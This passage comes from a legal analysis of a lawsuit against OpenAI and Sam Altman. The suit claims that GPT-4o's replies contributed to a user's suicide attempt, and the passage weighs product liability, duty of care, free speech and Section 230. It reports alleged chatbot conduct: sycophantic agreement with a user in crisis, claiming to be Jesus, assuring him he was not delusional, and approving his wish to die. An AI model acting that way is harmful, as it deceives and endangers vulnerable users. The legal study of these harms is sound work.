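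The reason for excluding services from strict product liability also supports treating ChatGPT as a product. Someone who hires a surgeon pays for skill and judgment. Since no surgeon can guarantee the outcome, the law requires only reasonable care. No person exercises judgment when a chatbot delivers an answer, so there is less reason to give OpenAI the same protection.

Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, is more skeptical because courts have typically viewed software as a service. The main case cited there is *General Business Systems v. State Board of Equalization* (1984), in which a California appeal court decided that the "true object" of a deal for software was the performance of services. But that case was about sales tax on programs delivered as punch cards, so it is weak support for a rule about injuries. The "true object" test is still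 useful here. Lines was presumably paying for more use of a program that answers by itself, not for anyone's time, which suggests a product. But OpenAI kept updating and monitoring the program for as long as he subscribed, which most people would call a service.

The complaint's phrase "product-like software" seems meant to invoke the Restatement's rule on analogies. The argument is that even if GPT-4o isn't a product in the full sense, OpenAI distributed it and people used it much like one. The label adds nothing to those facts. At an early stage of the case, a judge must assume that the alleged facts are true but need not accept the lawyers' classification of them.

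Other parts of the complaint will help OpenAI. In the fifth count, Lines's lawyers accuse the company of practicing medicine without a license, and they say the licensing statute protects people from harmful "medical services". California allows plaintiffs to plead inconsistent theories, so this wording isn't fatal to the product claim, but OpenAI's lawyers will surely quote it. They have a similar problem, since OpenAI has repeatedly called ChatGPT a product in public. Companies use that word loosely, as banks do when they call mortgages products, and neither side's vocabulary should count for much.

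### Books, charts and software

Even a tangible object can fall outside strict liability when the harm comes from the ideas in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who gathered wild mushrooms relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected their strict-liability claim against the publisher. The judges reasoned that the book's contents, unlike the physical book, were not a product. They worried that strict liability for ideas would make people afraid to share them.

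Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the Ninth Circuit explained this exception by describing a chart as a technical tool, closer to a compass than to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software might also count as a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), a plane crashed into a hill that the landing chart didn't show, and a California appeal court held that the chart was a product. This precedent is useful for Lines because the danger lay in the chart's information rather than in the paper it was printed on. The decision also binds trial judges in California, unlike *Winter*, which is a federal ruling.

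GPT-4o resembles both the chart and the mushroom book. Many people use it as a tool, to convert units or fix code, but Lines complains about replies on prophets, doubt and divine callings, which are much closer to the contents of a book. The remark about software in *Winter* also helps him less than it seems to, because it concerns programs that fail to do what their makers intended, whereas his lawyers contend that GPT-4o did exactly what OpenAI built it to do. To use the remark, they would have to define the intended result more broadly, as a conversation that is useful and leaves the user unharmed.

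Lines could better argue that he is suing over the system that produces ChatGPT's sentences. As a publisher, Putnam distributed sentences that an author had already written. OpenAI built and tuned its system, so it can change what millions of future replies will be like without reading or approving any of them. Whether a court will let Lines separate the system from the sentences is partly a question of free speech, but judges in three earlier cases had to attempt the same separation when deciding what counts as a product.

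### Three rulings on apps and platforms

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the only one of the three about a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with artificial characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the app was a service. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, allowed the strict-liability claims to proceed. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects in the app's design. In a sentence quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she called Character.AI a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

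Lawyers disagree about how much Judge Conway decided. Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the early Character.AI cases, summarizes the ruling as holding that the company's model is a product and "not merely a service". *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), from the defense firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the question "remained open". Neither summary is quite right. Judge Conway accepted that the app was a product, but only for claims about its design, and only on the assumption that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties settled before Garcia had to prove them. More usefully, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that the judge rejected a blanket rule for software and looked at how the app worked.

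The other two rulings came a month apart and reached opposite results about the same companies. Thousands of families and school districts had sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that the platforms addicted young users. Some of the cases went to Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles, in a coordinated state proceeding much like the one against OpenAI, and others went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland.

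In October 2023 Judge Kuhl rejected the product-liability claims in ruling on the companies' demurrer, a motion arguing that a claim fails in law even if every alleged fact is true. She reasoned that courts had designed the doctrine for tangible goods and that it fit poorly with interactive platforms, whose effect on each person depended on how that person used them. She thought ordinary negligence suited the problem better and let that claim continue.

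Another California trial judge had reached a similar view that March in *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms*, finding Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" because it connects its users, as National Law Review notes. That reason doesn't apply to ChatGPT, because Lines wasn't using it to reach other people and no other user wrote the messages that he says harmed him. Judge Kuhl's concern about individual interaction is much harder for him to answer, since few kinds of software adapt to their users more than a chatbot does.

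In November 2023, Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to classify the platforms as a whole and instead considered whether each feature the families had challenged was more like tangible property or more like ideas and expression. Parental controls and age checks, for example, qualified as products because parents already use physical versions, such as childproof caps, and because these tools can be defective regardless of the content they restrict.

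This approach would probably suit Lines best, but it would be hardest to apply to sycophancy, which seems to have affected him most. A mechanism that ends a dangerous conversation resembles the automatic shutoff on a space heater, so its absence looks like a missing safety device. Memory is also fairly easy to treat as a component, because engineers built it separately and users can turn it off, though there is little evidence that it affected Lines before his overdose. Sycophancy is the least like a component. People can identify it only by reading the replies, and a judge might decide that a tendency to agree is just a description of what GPT-4o wrote.

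Lines can answer that a chatbot's tendencies result from its design. One flattering reply might be a matter of content, but if GPT-4o flattered users across millions of unrelated conversations because of the rewards OpenAI used in training, the common cause is the design. He would need evidence from many users to make that case, and suing alongside about 33 other sets of plaintiffs should help him get it.

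None of the three rulings binds Judge Schulman. Judge Conway applied Florida law, Judge Gonzalez Rogers sits in a different court system, and Judge Kuhl is a trial judge like him. San Diego Superior Court's *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023) quotes California's rule that a trial court's written ruling "has no precedential value". Judge Kuhl's ruling is still likely to influence him strongly because she applied the same state's law in the same kind of proceeding.

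The outcome looks close. Lines has a good chance of persuading a court to treat the missing cut-off as a product defect, and a weaker chance of persuading it to treat the chatbot's personality as one. Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, may rule on the question first. In a case over a murder-suicide, he refused to pause a suit against OpenAI in favor of a related one in state court, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported.

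### If ChatGPT is a service

If Lines loses this argument, he can still pursue the negligence claims in his third and fourth counts, but he would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and OpenAI would no longer bear the burden of justifying the design.

Those counts may also depend on the product question more than they appear to. In *Jacobs*, the judge dismissed a claim for *negligent* design based on the finding that Facebook was more like a service. Lines's third count is headed "Negligence (Design Defect)" and alleges that the defendants were careless in "designing their product". OpenAI could argue that this is really a product liability claim and must fail if the other product liability claims do. Judges usually allow a plaintiff to amend, so Lines's lawyers could easily restate it as ordinary negligence, the kind of claim that survived before Judge Kuhl.

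In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the first of the social media cases, brought by a young woman known in court as K.G.M., who said that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had damaged her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. In March the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn of the dangers. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

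That verdict should encourage Lines, because the jurors blamed the design of software without having to decide whether the software was a product. They also accepted that the design was a substantial factor in a psychological injury, a causal link that defendants had long treated as the weak point of such claims. But K.G.M. started using the platforms as a child and continued for years, whereas Lines was an adult, and the most harmful exchanges he quotes from before his overdose span four weeks.

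### Whether OpenAI owed Lines a duty

Before a jury can consider whether OpenAI was careless, a judge must decide that the company owed Lines a duty of care. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. But they generally have no duty to rescue someone from a danger they did not create, unless the two have a special relationship, such as a hospital and its patient.

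OpenAI's most promising precedent is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally killed himself in 1979, at 24, after receiving counseling from pastors at a Los Angeles church. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who aren't therapists have no duty to make such a referral, even when a suicide is foreseeable. It distinguished earlier cases about hospitals, which had patients in their care and controlled the patients' surroundings. It also feared that lawsuits would discourage people from counseling those in distress.

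Much of what Lines says OpenAI should have done resembles what the Nallys wanted from the church. He says that GPT-4o gave him no crisis line when he asked for help on the last evening, never ended a conversation, and never brought in a human being. OpenAI will ask why a company that had never met Lines should have a duty to refer him if pastors who knew Nally personally had no such duty. It can also adapt the court's concern about discouraging counselors by warning that liability would push chatbot makers to shut down any conversation about distress.

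OpenAI is already disputing that it had a duty to warn in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is stronger there than it would be against Lines, because the Florida victims were strangers to OpenAI and the attacker chose to harm them. Lines was a paying customer who says he told the chatbot about his diagnosis and his wish to leave his life.

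*Nally* is also limited to failures to help, but Lines alleges that GPT-4o made him worse too. He says it suggested a divine calling when he suspected that he was delusional, and approved when he wanted to be gone. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court repeated that the absence of a duty to protect others doesn't excuse defendants who create or increase the danger. Lines would do better to base his negligence claim on the replies that encouraged him and use the missing crisis line as evidence of how little care OpenAI took.

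The court's reasons in *Nally* also apply better to a church than to a software company. The pastors offered religious guidance without charge, and California had deliberately exempted clergy from its licensing rules for counselors. OpenAI sold Lines a subscription. A judge worried about discouraging volunteers might be less worried about discouraging a business that can pay for clinicians, testing and insurance.

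*Garcia* also gives Lines some support, because Judge Conway found that the defendants owed a duty sufficient for the negligence claim (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). She was applying Florida law to a case about a child, so a California judge could distinguish her decision on both grounds. Still, duty looks like a smaller obstacle for Lines than the product question. A court would have to read *Nally* very broadly to conclude that a company may sell a program that encourages a suicidal customer and owe him no duty of care.

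### Whether strict liability can reach Sam Altman

Lines brings both strict-liability counts against Altman personally as well as the companies, alleging that Altman took part in designing, manufacturing, distributing and selling GPT-4o.

The claim against Altman is probably the weakest use of strict liability in the complaint. California applies the doctrine to businesses that bring a product to market. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), for instance, an appeal court applied it to Amazon after a laptop battery sold on its site exploded, calling the company "an integral part of the overall producing and marketing enterprise". Altman was important to OpenAI's enterprise, but he ran it as an executive, and Lines's subscription was with OpenAI.

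Lines's lawyers can point to the principle that company officers are liable for wrongs they personally commit. Working for a company doesn't protect an executive who drives its truck into someone, for example. But strict liability doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong. If taking part in GPT-4o's design were enough, every engineer who worked on it would be strictly liable for every injury it caused, and California courts are unlikely to welcome that result. Altman had far more control than an engineer, but that is a better reason to ask whether he was careless than to hold him liable even if he wasn't.

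The founders of Character.AI were also defendants in *Garcia*, but the ruling on them that Rinkerman describes is of little help to Lines. It concerned the Florida court's power over two people from outside the state. Judge Conway found that the court had this power based on the allegation that the company was their alter ego, meaning that they and the company were not truly separate. Altman lives in California, so Lines doesn't need that theory to bring him into court. Lines would need much more to show that OpenAI, which has outside investors and thousands of employees, was Altman's alter ego.

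Negligence is a more realistic route. A jury could find that Altman himself acted unreasonably if he cut short safety work after his staff had warned him, and being an officer is no defense. Lines also brings the seventh count, for negligent undertaking, against Altman alone. Arnold & Porter warn that courts have been reluctant to turn general statements about safety into legal duties, and that these claims are likely to depend on specific promises and on whether anyone relied on them. Lines seems to rely more on what Altman did than on what he promised, which may help the claim.

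Lines would still have to connect Altman's decisions to his injury. The alleged overruling came before the May 2024 launch, and OpenAI had changed GPT-4o several times by March 2025. Evidence that Altman knew about the flattery, or chose to tolerate it because users kept coming back, would help Lines much more than another account of the launch. The strange emails that reportedly reached Altman that March are a possible lead, but Lines would have to show that they arrived early enough for Altman to act before March 28.

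## Whether the claim attacks design or speech

OpenAI also has a First Amendment defense, which could defeat the negligence counts as well as the strict-liability ones. Everything that Lines says harmed him reached him as words. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and the Supreme Court has long treated a damages award under state law as government action. If GPT-4o's replies are protected speech, the claim may fail even if it calls them a design defect.

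Character Technologies raised this objection in *Garcia*. According to Daily Journal, its lawyers argued that the complaint "squarely alleges that a user was harmed by speech" and compared it to failed suits over music, films and video games. Lines's complaint is open to the same objection. Tech Justice Law says that consumers don't expect a chatbot to encourage delusional convictions, which is a criticism of what the replies meant.

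Lines's best answer, which he would also give on the product question, is that he is challenging how GPT-4o chooses its replies and keeps a conversation going, whatever the topic. A jury could condemn that design without condemning any religious idea. Judge Kuhl accepted a similar argument when she let the negligence claim against the social media companies continue. The families alleged that the platforms' features harmed children regardless of what the children watched.

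The argument is harder to make about a chatbot. A newspaper has no free-speech defense if its delivery van hits a pedestrian, because the injury has nothing to do with what the newspaper printed. If GPT-4o's tendency to agree hurt Lines, it did so only because he read the replies and believed them.

### A song blamed for a suicide

The closest California precedent is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988). John McCollum, a 19-year-old with emotional problems and a history of alcohol abuse, killed himself in 1984 after an evening of listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His parents sued Osbourne and the record company, pointing to the song "Suicide Solution" and alleging that Osbourne had cultivated a bond with troubled young fans. The trial judge dismissed the case on a demurrer, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal. It held that the First Amendment protected the music unless it amounted to incitement,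 which required that Osbourne intended to cause an imminent suicide and that the song was likely to cause one.

*McCollum* binds Judge Schulman unless he can distinguish it, and he probably can. The appeal court contrasted Osbourne's records with *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its roving disc jockey. Two teenagers raced to reach him, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and said that the First Amendment doesn't excuse physical injury just because someone caused it with words. The *McCollum* judges stressed that Osbourne, unlike the station, had not urged anyone to act in real time or interacted with particular listeners, whereas Lines alleges that GPT-4o did both.

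If Judge Schulman applied the incitement test anyway, Lines would almost certainly fail it, because nobody at OpenAI intended him to attempt suicide or knew about the conversation. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that protecting chatbot output would defeat most injury claims for this reason. But the test makes little sense here. A songwriter who wanted a listener to die could lose his protection, while a chatbot maker would nearly always keep it because no person was following the conversation.

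Courts have recognized exceptions other than incitement. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court rejected a young woman's free-speech defense and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend, by phone and text, to go through with suicide. Lines makes a similar argument in the sixth count, accusing OpenAI of violating section 401(a) of the California Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Lines alleges that a human "would face criminal prosecution for the same conduct".

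That may be true of a human who meant what GPT-4o wrote, but the statute requires deliberate encouragement. McCollum's parents relied on the same section and lost because they couldn't show that intent. The sixth count also weakens the first, since it treats the words themselves as the wrong. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* defends the general principle that software shouldn't immunize conduct that would be illegal for a person. The principle is attractive but leaves open whose intent should count when no person wrote the words.

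### Whose speech it would be

In May 2025, Judge Conway ruled in *Garcia* that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She found that the company had compared its chatbots to media protected by the First Amendment without adequately explaining why words strung together by a language model are expression.

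Her ruling left the question open, though Tech Justice Law's summary says that the outputs "are not protected speech". The free-speech group FIRE urged her in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) to let a higher court review the issue immediately, but she refused that July. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that no appeals court has reviewed her decision, because the case settled in January 2026.

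No court appears to have settled the question since. Judge Seeborg's April 2026 order in the murder-suicide case addressed whether to wait for the state courts, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The Florida State shooting case may produce a ruling sooner than Lines's. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has told the court there that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from the suit.

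GPT-4o has no constitutional rights, and Lines wrote only his side of the conversation. Any speech rights in the chatbot's replies would therefore belong to OpenAI, as the speaker, or the public, as listeners.

Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that an AI company exercises editorial control when it selects training data, sets the model's objectives and shapes its guardrails. Barthold draws on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts according to their own standards. This is the most serious challenge to Lines's theory because it treats the design itself as expression. If choosing reward signals is like setting an editorial policy, suing over the signals instead of the chatbot's words would not avoid a First Amendment defense.

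However, the *Moody* majority said it wasn't deciding about feeds that simply give users what their behavior suggests they want, and training a model to produce whatever users like comes close to that. Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, also questioned whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves the choice to an AI. OpenAI would also have trouble claiming sycophancy as an editorial choice, because it would have to defend as its own message the flattery that its published Model Spec tells the model to avoid.

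*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib, makes the strongest case against First Amendment protection. He argues that when a model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating, because its makers don't know what it will write and may disagree with it. This fits the March 2025 conversations well, since it is hard to identify anything OpenAI was trying to tell Lines when GPT-4o promised to appear to him as Jesus.

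The argument from listeners' rights avoids this difficulty. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, whatever rights the foreign senders had. On this view, a law forbidding chatbots to criticize the president would violate users' rights even if no human had written the criticism. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a similar warning from Branum, speaking for FIRE, that without protection the government could bar chatbots from recognizing more than two genders.

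These examples are persuasive, and courts will probably protect a good deal of chatbot output eventually. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, claims only that "many" outputs are protected, which seems right. But here the listener is suing. OpenAI would be using other users' right to hear such replies to defeat the claim of a man who says the replies he received nearly killed him. The Supreme Court has also said that freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker, which again raises the problem of identifying one.

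A listener also has an interest in knowing what he is listening to, so his right to receive ideas and judge them for himself gives little support to a product that misleads him about who is offering them. On March 23 Lines said he hoped that GPT-4o was "real", and it continued to present itself as Jesus. When he expressed doubt, it told him that he wasn't delusional, "not even a little". His lawyers allege that it never told him he was talking to an automated system.

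Broad liability could also affect other users. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* warns that companies facing it will restrict what their models can say, starting with some of the most useful information. A grieving believer who asks a chatbot for comforting words from scripture could be refused because OpenAI can't reliably distinguish faith from mania.

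Even if the replies are speech, OpenAI could be liable for some of them, but strict liability would be the hardest to establish. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law after ChatGPT falsely named a radio host as an embezzler. The host argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent facts was negligent in itself. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the judge rejected this argument because it amounted to strict liability, and the law required proof of fault. Her decision doesn't bind California courts, but OpenAI could use the same reasoning against Lines's first count.

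### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually can't sue Facebook over a stranger's post. But it doesn't protect a company from liability for content that the company was responsible for creating, even "in part".

Text from a language model fits this protection poorly. OpenAI could argue that GPT-4o learned from other people's writing and that Lines supplied the idea that he was the son of man. But nobody else wrote the sentence telling him he was "consecrated". Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have both said it doesn't cover generative AI, and National Law Review calls the defense highly unlikely to succeed.

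OpenAI reportedly invoked Section 230 in at least one ChatGPT injury case, in its November 2025 answer to a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. Defendants routinely list every defense they might want later, so the filing doesn't show how much weight OpenAI gives this one. No judge appears to have ruled on the defense in a ChatGPT injury case, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that Judge Conway didn't address Section 230 in *Garcia*.

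The Section 230 defense also conflicts with the claim of editorial control, because Section 230 applies only to someone else's words. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own expression. OpenAI could avoid the contradiction by relying only on listeners' rights.

Lines may not need to win the argument over who wrote the replies. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men killed in a high-speed car crash sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat. Shortly before the crash, one of the men had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for recording speeds above 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this. The Ninth Circuit let their negligent-design claim proceed. It reasoned that they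 were suing Snap as a designer, and that Snap could have made the app safer without changing anything its users posted.

The lawyers in the K.G.M. trial also focused on design features to get around Section 230, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. But *Lemmon* is about Section 230 and doesn't resolve the First Amendment question. The speed filter was also dangerous regardless of what the picture showed, because the harm came from driving fast. Lines can use *Lemmon* easily for a missing cut-off, but less easily for sycophancy, because correcting it means changing what the replies say.

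### Which defects would survive

The reasoning in *Lemmon* also suggests a way to sort the alleged defects under the First Amendment, by whether OpenAI could have fixed each one without changing what GPT-4o said. The last column is a prediction of the outcome if a court decided that the replies were protected speech but still allowed claims about the software around them.

| Alleged defect | Possible fix | Would the fix change the replies? | Likely result |
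|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Stop saving or reusing sensitive details | Only indirectly | Survives |
| No automatic cut-off | Pause or end the chat | No, but the user's words would trigger it | Probably survives |
| No crisis routing | Alert a trained person or a chosen contact | No | Probably survives |
| Questions that prolong a chat | Ask fewer of them | Yes | Doubtful |
| Human-like style | Sound less like a friend | Yes | Doubtful |
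| Sycophancy | Train the model to agree less | Yes | Survives only if the court accepts it as a general tendency |
| Speaking as God | Refuse the role | Yes | Probably fails |

OpenAI could object that a cut-off isn't neutral, since it would apply only when someone talks about self-harm, and courts distrust rules that single out a subject. The best response is that the cut-off is meant to prevent a death, not to suppress an opinion. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* describes the more lenient test courts use for rules with that kind of purpose. The rule must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, avoid burdening much more speech than necessary, and leave people other ways to communicate. A temporary pause would meet this test more easily than a permanent ban on the topic.

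Crisis routing should be even easier to defend. Rinkerman notes that in May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets an adult name someone the company may notify after automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. The feature can work without changing the chatbot's reply. Requiring ChatGPT to include a crisis line in its replies is a little different, because the court would be dictating a message.

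Questions at the end of replies are hard to separate from speech. In her 2023 ruling on social media, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that the First Amendment barred claims over the timing and clustering of the platforms' own notifications, because fixing that problem would have required the companies to change when and how much they spoke. OpenAI can make the same argument about GPT-4o's offers to keep talking.

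Lines's claim would be stronger if he could point to a standing instruction. Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* describes another suit, which alleges that OpenAI told GPT-4o to "never change or quit the conversation". If that instruction applied to every chat, it would be strong evidence of a design that prolonged conversations whatever the topic. If OpenAI wrote it only for users in distress, the company could defend it as a judgment that abandoning a suicidal person would be worse than continuing to talk. Lines's complaint doesn't quote the instruction, but it might be one of the "conflicting programming directives" that his lawyers mention without identifying.

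Sycophancy is the most important of the doubtful cases. Lines's experts could measure it without asking jurors to judge any belief. They could ask GPT-4o the same question many times, change only the user's stated opinion, and count how often the answer changes to match. A high rate across tax law, cooking and theology would support his argument that the defect lies in how the model selects replies.

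Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* interprets Judge Conway's product ruling in *Garcia* as covering only failures such as missing age checks and content controls. On that reading, the ruling gives little support to Lines's sycophancy claim, and a judge who followed it closely could dismiss that claim while letting the cut-off claim go to a jury.

The replies in the voice of Jesus are the hardest to describe as design rather than content. Novelists and screenwriters write dialogue for God, and many users want a chatbot to play a character. Lines could narrow his claim to the failure to tell a sincerely confused user that he was talking to software. Courts are more willing to require sellers to disclose plain facts about their products, and OpenAI could still offer role-play to people who know that it is role-play. But that argument fits better in his second count, on failure to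 warn.

Lines's requests for a court order are more vulnerable to a free-speech objection than his request for damages. A judge who told OpenAI which questions its chatbot must refuse would control future conversations with millions of people who aren't in the case. The judge could deny that part of the order and still let Lines seek compensation for a missing safeguard.

The jury will probably read the most disturbing replies even if only the claims about safeguards and memory survive, because the First Amendment generally allows a plaintiff to use words as evidence of something else. The judge would have to tell jurors how they may use that evidence. They could consider the March 22 exchange, in which Lines told the chatbot to let him die, when deciding whether a safe system would have stopped the conversation there, but they couldn't hold OpenAI liable simply because they found the chatbot's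 next reply appalling.

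## What an ordinary consumer would expect

If a court accepts that GPT-4o is a product and lets Lines challenge its design, he can try to prove a defect under the consumer-expectation test. In paragraph 156 of the complaint, Tech Justice Law writes that consumers expect a chatbot not to encourage delusions during a mental health crisis. Almost everyone would share that expectation, but under California law that may not be enough to prove a defect.

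### Where the test came from

The consumer expectations test comes from warranty law. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court reasoned that a seller who puts a product on the market implies that it will work safely. An earlier edition of the Restatement then defined an unreasonably dangerous product as one more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would contemplate. The definition was meant to protect sellers of products like butter and liquor, whose risks are common knowledge.

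In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a loader tipped over on a slope and injured its operator. The California court made consumers' expectations a minimum that every product must meet, and added the risk-benefit test for dangers that consumers know too little about to judge. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a sharp turn threw a bus passenger from a seat with no handrail in reach. She offered photographs of the bus but no expert testimony, and the court held that jurors could decide for themselves what safety features a bus should have.

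The main limit on the consumer-expectations test comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Another car hit Terri Soule's Camaro, and a front wheel collapsed backward and crushed the floor into her ankles. She blamed a weld, a bracket and the shape of the frame. The judge told the jury it could use either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-benefit test, and it awarded her $1.65 million. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have left out consumer expectations, because ordinary drivers don't know how a frame and a bracket should behave in such a crash. The test applies only when users' everyday experience shows that a design fell below minimum safety assumptions. A car that explodes while idling at a stoplight would still fail it. The court upheld Soule's award because the trial had focused on risks and benefits.

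### What Lines would have to prove

Judges explain the test to juries using the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a standard instruction with four elements:

1. The defendant made, distributed or sold the product.
2. The product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected when someone used or misused it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
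3. The plaintiff suffered harm.
4. The product's failure to perform safely was a substantial factor in that harm.

Before giving the instruction, the judge must decide whether ordinary consumers can form reasonable minimum expectations about the product in the circumstances of the injury. If the point is arguable, the judge can let the jury decide it.

Under the consumer-expectations test, OpenAI couldn't use experts to argue that GPT-4o's benefits to millions of people outweighed its risks. Lines generally couldn't call experts to say what consumers expect, either, and what scientists knew about the danger would be irrelevant. Jurors would probably hear much of this evidence anyway, because Lines pleads both tests, but the judge would have to tell them not to use it for this one.

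### Can jurors judge a chatbot without experts?

Lines can argue that jurors know what a safe conversation looks like. Many of them will have used ChatGPT, and they don't need to understand reward signals to read the March 1 exchange, in which Lines worried that he was delusional and GPT-4o suggested a divine calling.

The consumer-expectations test can still apply to a complicated product. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), an airbag failed to open in a crash, and an appeal court held that the trial judge was wrong to rule the test out. Few drivers could explain how an airbag works, but they know what it is for. Still, it is hard to predict when courts will allow the test. When airbags opened in minor collisions, one California appeal court allowed it in *Bresnahan v. Chrysler Corp* (1995), and another refused it in *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999).

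OpenAI's best recent precedent is the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which the court published three months before Lines sued. Four days after buying a Tesla, Mallory Harcourt left the key fob inside and the doors open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her. She argued that consumers expect a two-year-old to be unable to operate a car. The court said this might be true but held that it wasn't enough. Nearly every injury from a product is unexpected, so if that were enough, nearly every product that hurt someone would be defective. The judges doubted that consumers share any assumptions about how a car should protect against a toddler operating it.

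Paragraph 156 has the same weakness as Harcourt's argument. It describes a result that consumers wouldn't expect but doesn't say which feature should have prevented it. The lawyers list features two paragraphs later, but "conflicting programming directives" sounds at least as technical as a Camaro's bracket, and few people have a view on how sensitive a moderation classifier should be. Recognizing mania is also difficult, and nothing in Lines's February 16 question about the Mormon canon showed that he was ill.

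Lines would do better to rely on the most obvious failures. An ordinary person would expect a chatbot to urge emergency help when a user indicates he has taken an overdose, and not to tell a confused man that he is speaking with Jesus. In *Akers v. Kelly Co.* (1985), a plate on a loading dock flew apart and injured a worker. The appeal court thought that even a juror who had never seen such a plate might react, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." *Soule* later narrowed the test, but its example of an exploding car appeals to the same intuition. OpenAI would answer that Lines's messages on the last evening were indirect and that he had been addressing the chatbot as Jesus for days.

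Judge Schulman will probably refuse to apply the consumer-expectations test to a general claim that the chatbot encourages delusions. A claim about the replies from the last evening has a better chance of reaching a jury under that test. Harcourt's case ended when the test was refused because she had given up the risk-benefit test. Lines has not given it up, so a refusal wouldn't end the first count. Whether the consumer-expectations test applies will also come up in other suits against OpenAI, because Adam Raine's parents make the same argument, as Ayanian notes.

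### Whose expectations count

Jurors must ask what a hypothetical reasonable consumer would expect, not what the plaintiff expected. This is awkward for Lines, whose lawyers stress that GPT-4o was especially dangerous to people with bipolar disorder. Most consumers don't have the disorder and may never have thought about how a chatbot should respond to someone who does.

Lines can easily show that users like him were foreseeable. Tech Justice Law cites an estimate that about 3 percent of American adults live with bipolar disorder. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The complaint puts this at 800,000 people, but 0.07 percent of 800 million is 560,000. That is still a large number, but OpenAI published the percentage seven months after the overdose, so it doesn't prove what the company knew in March.

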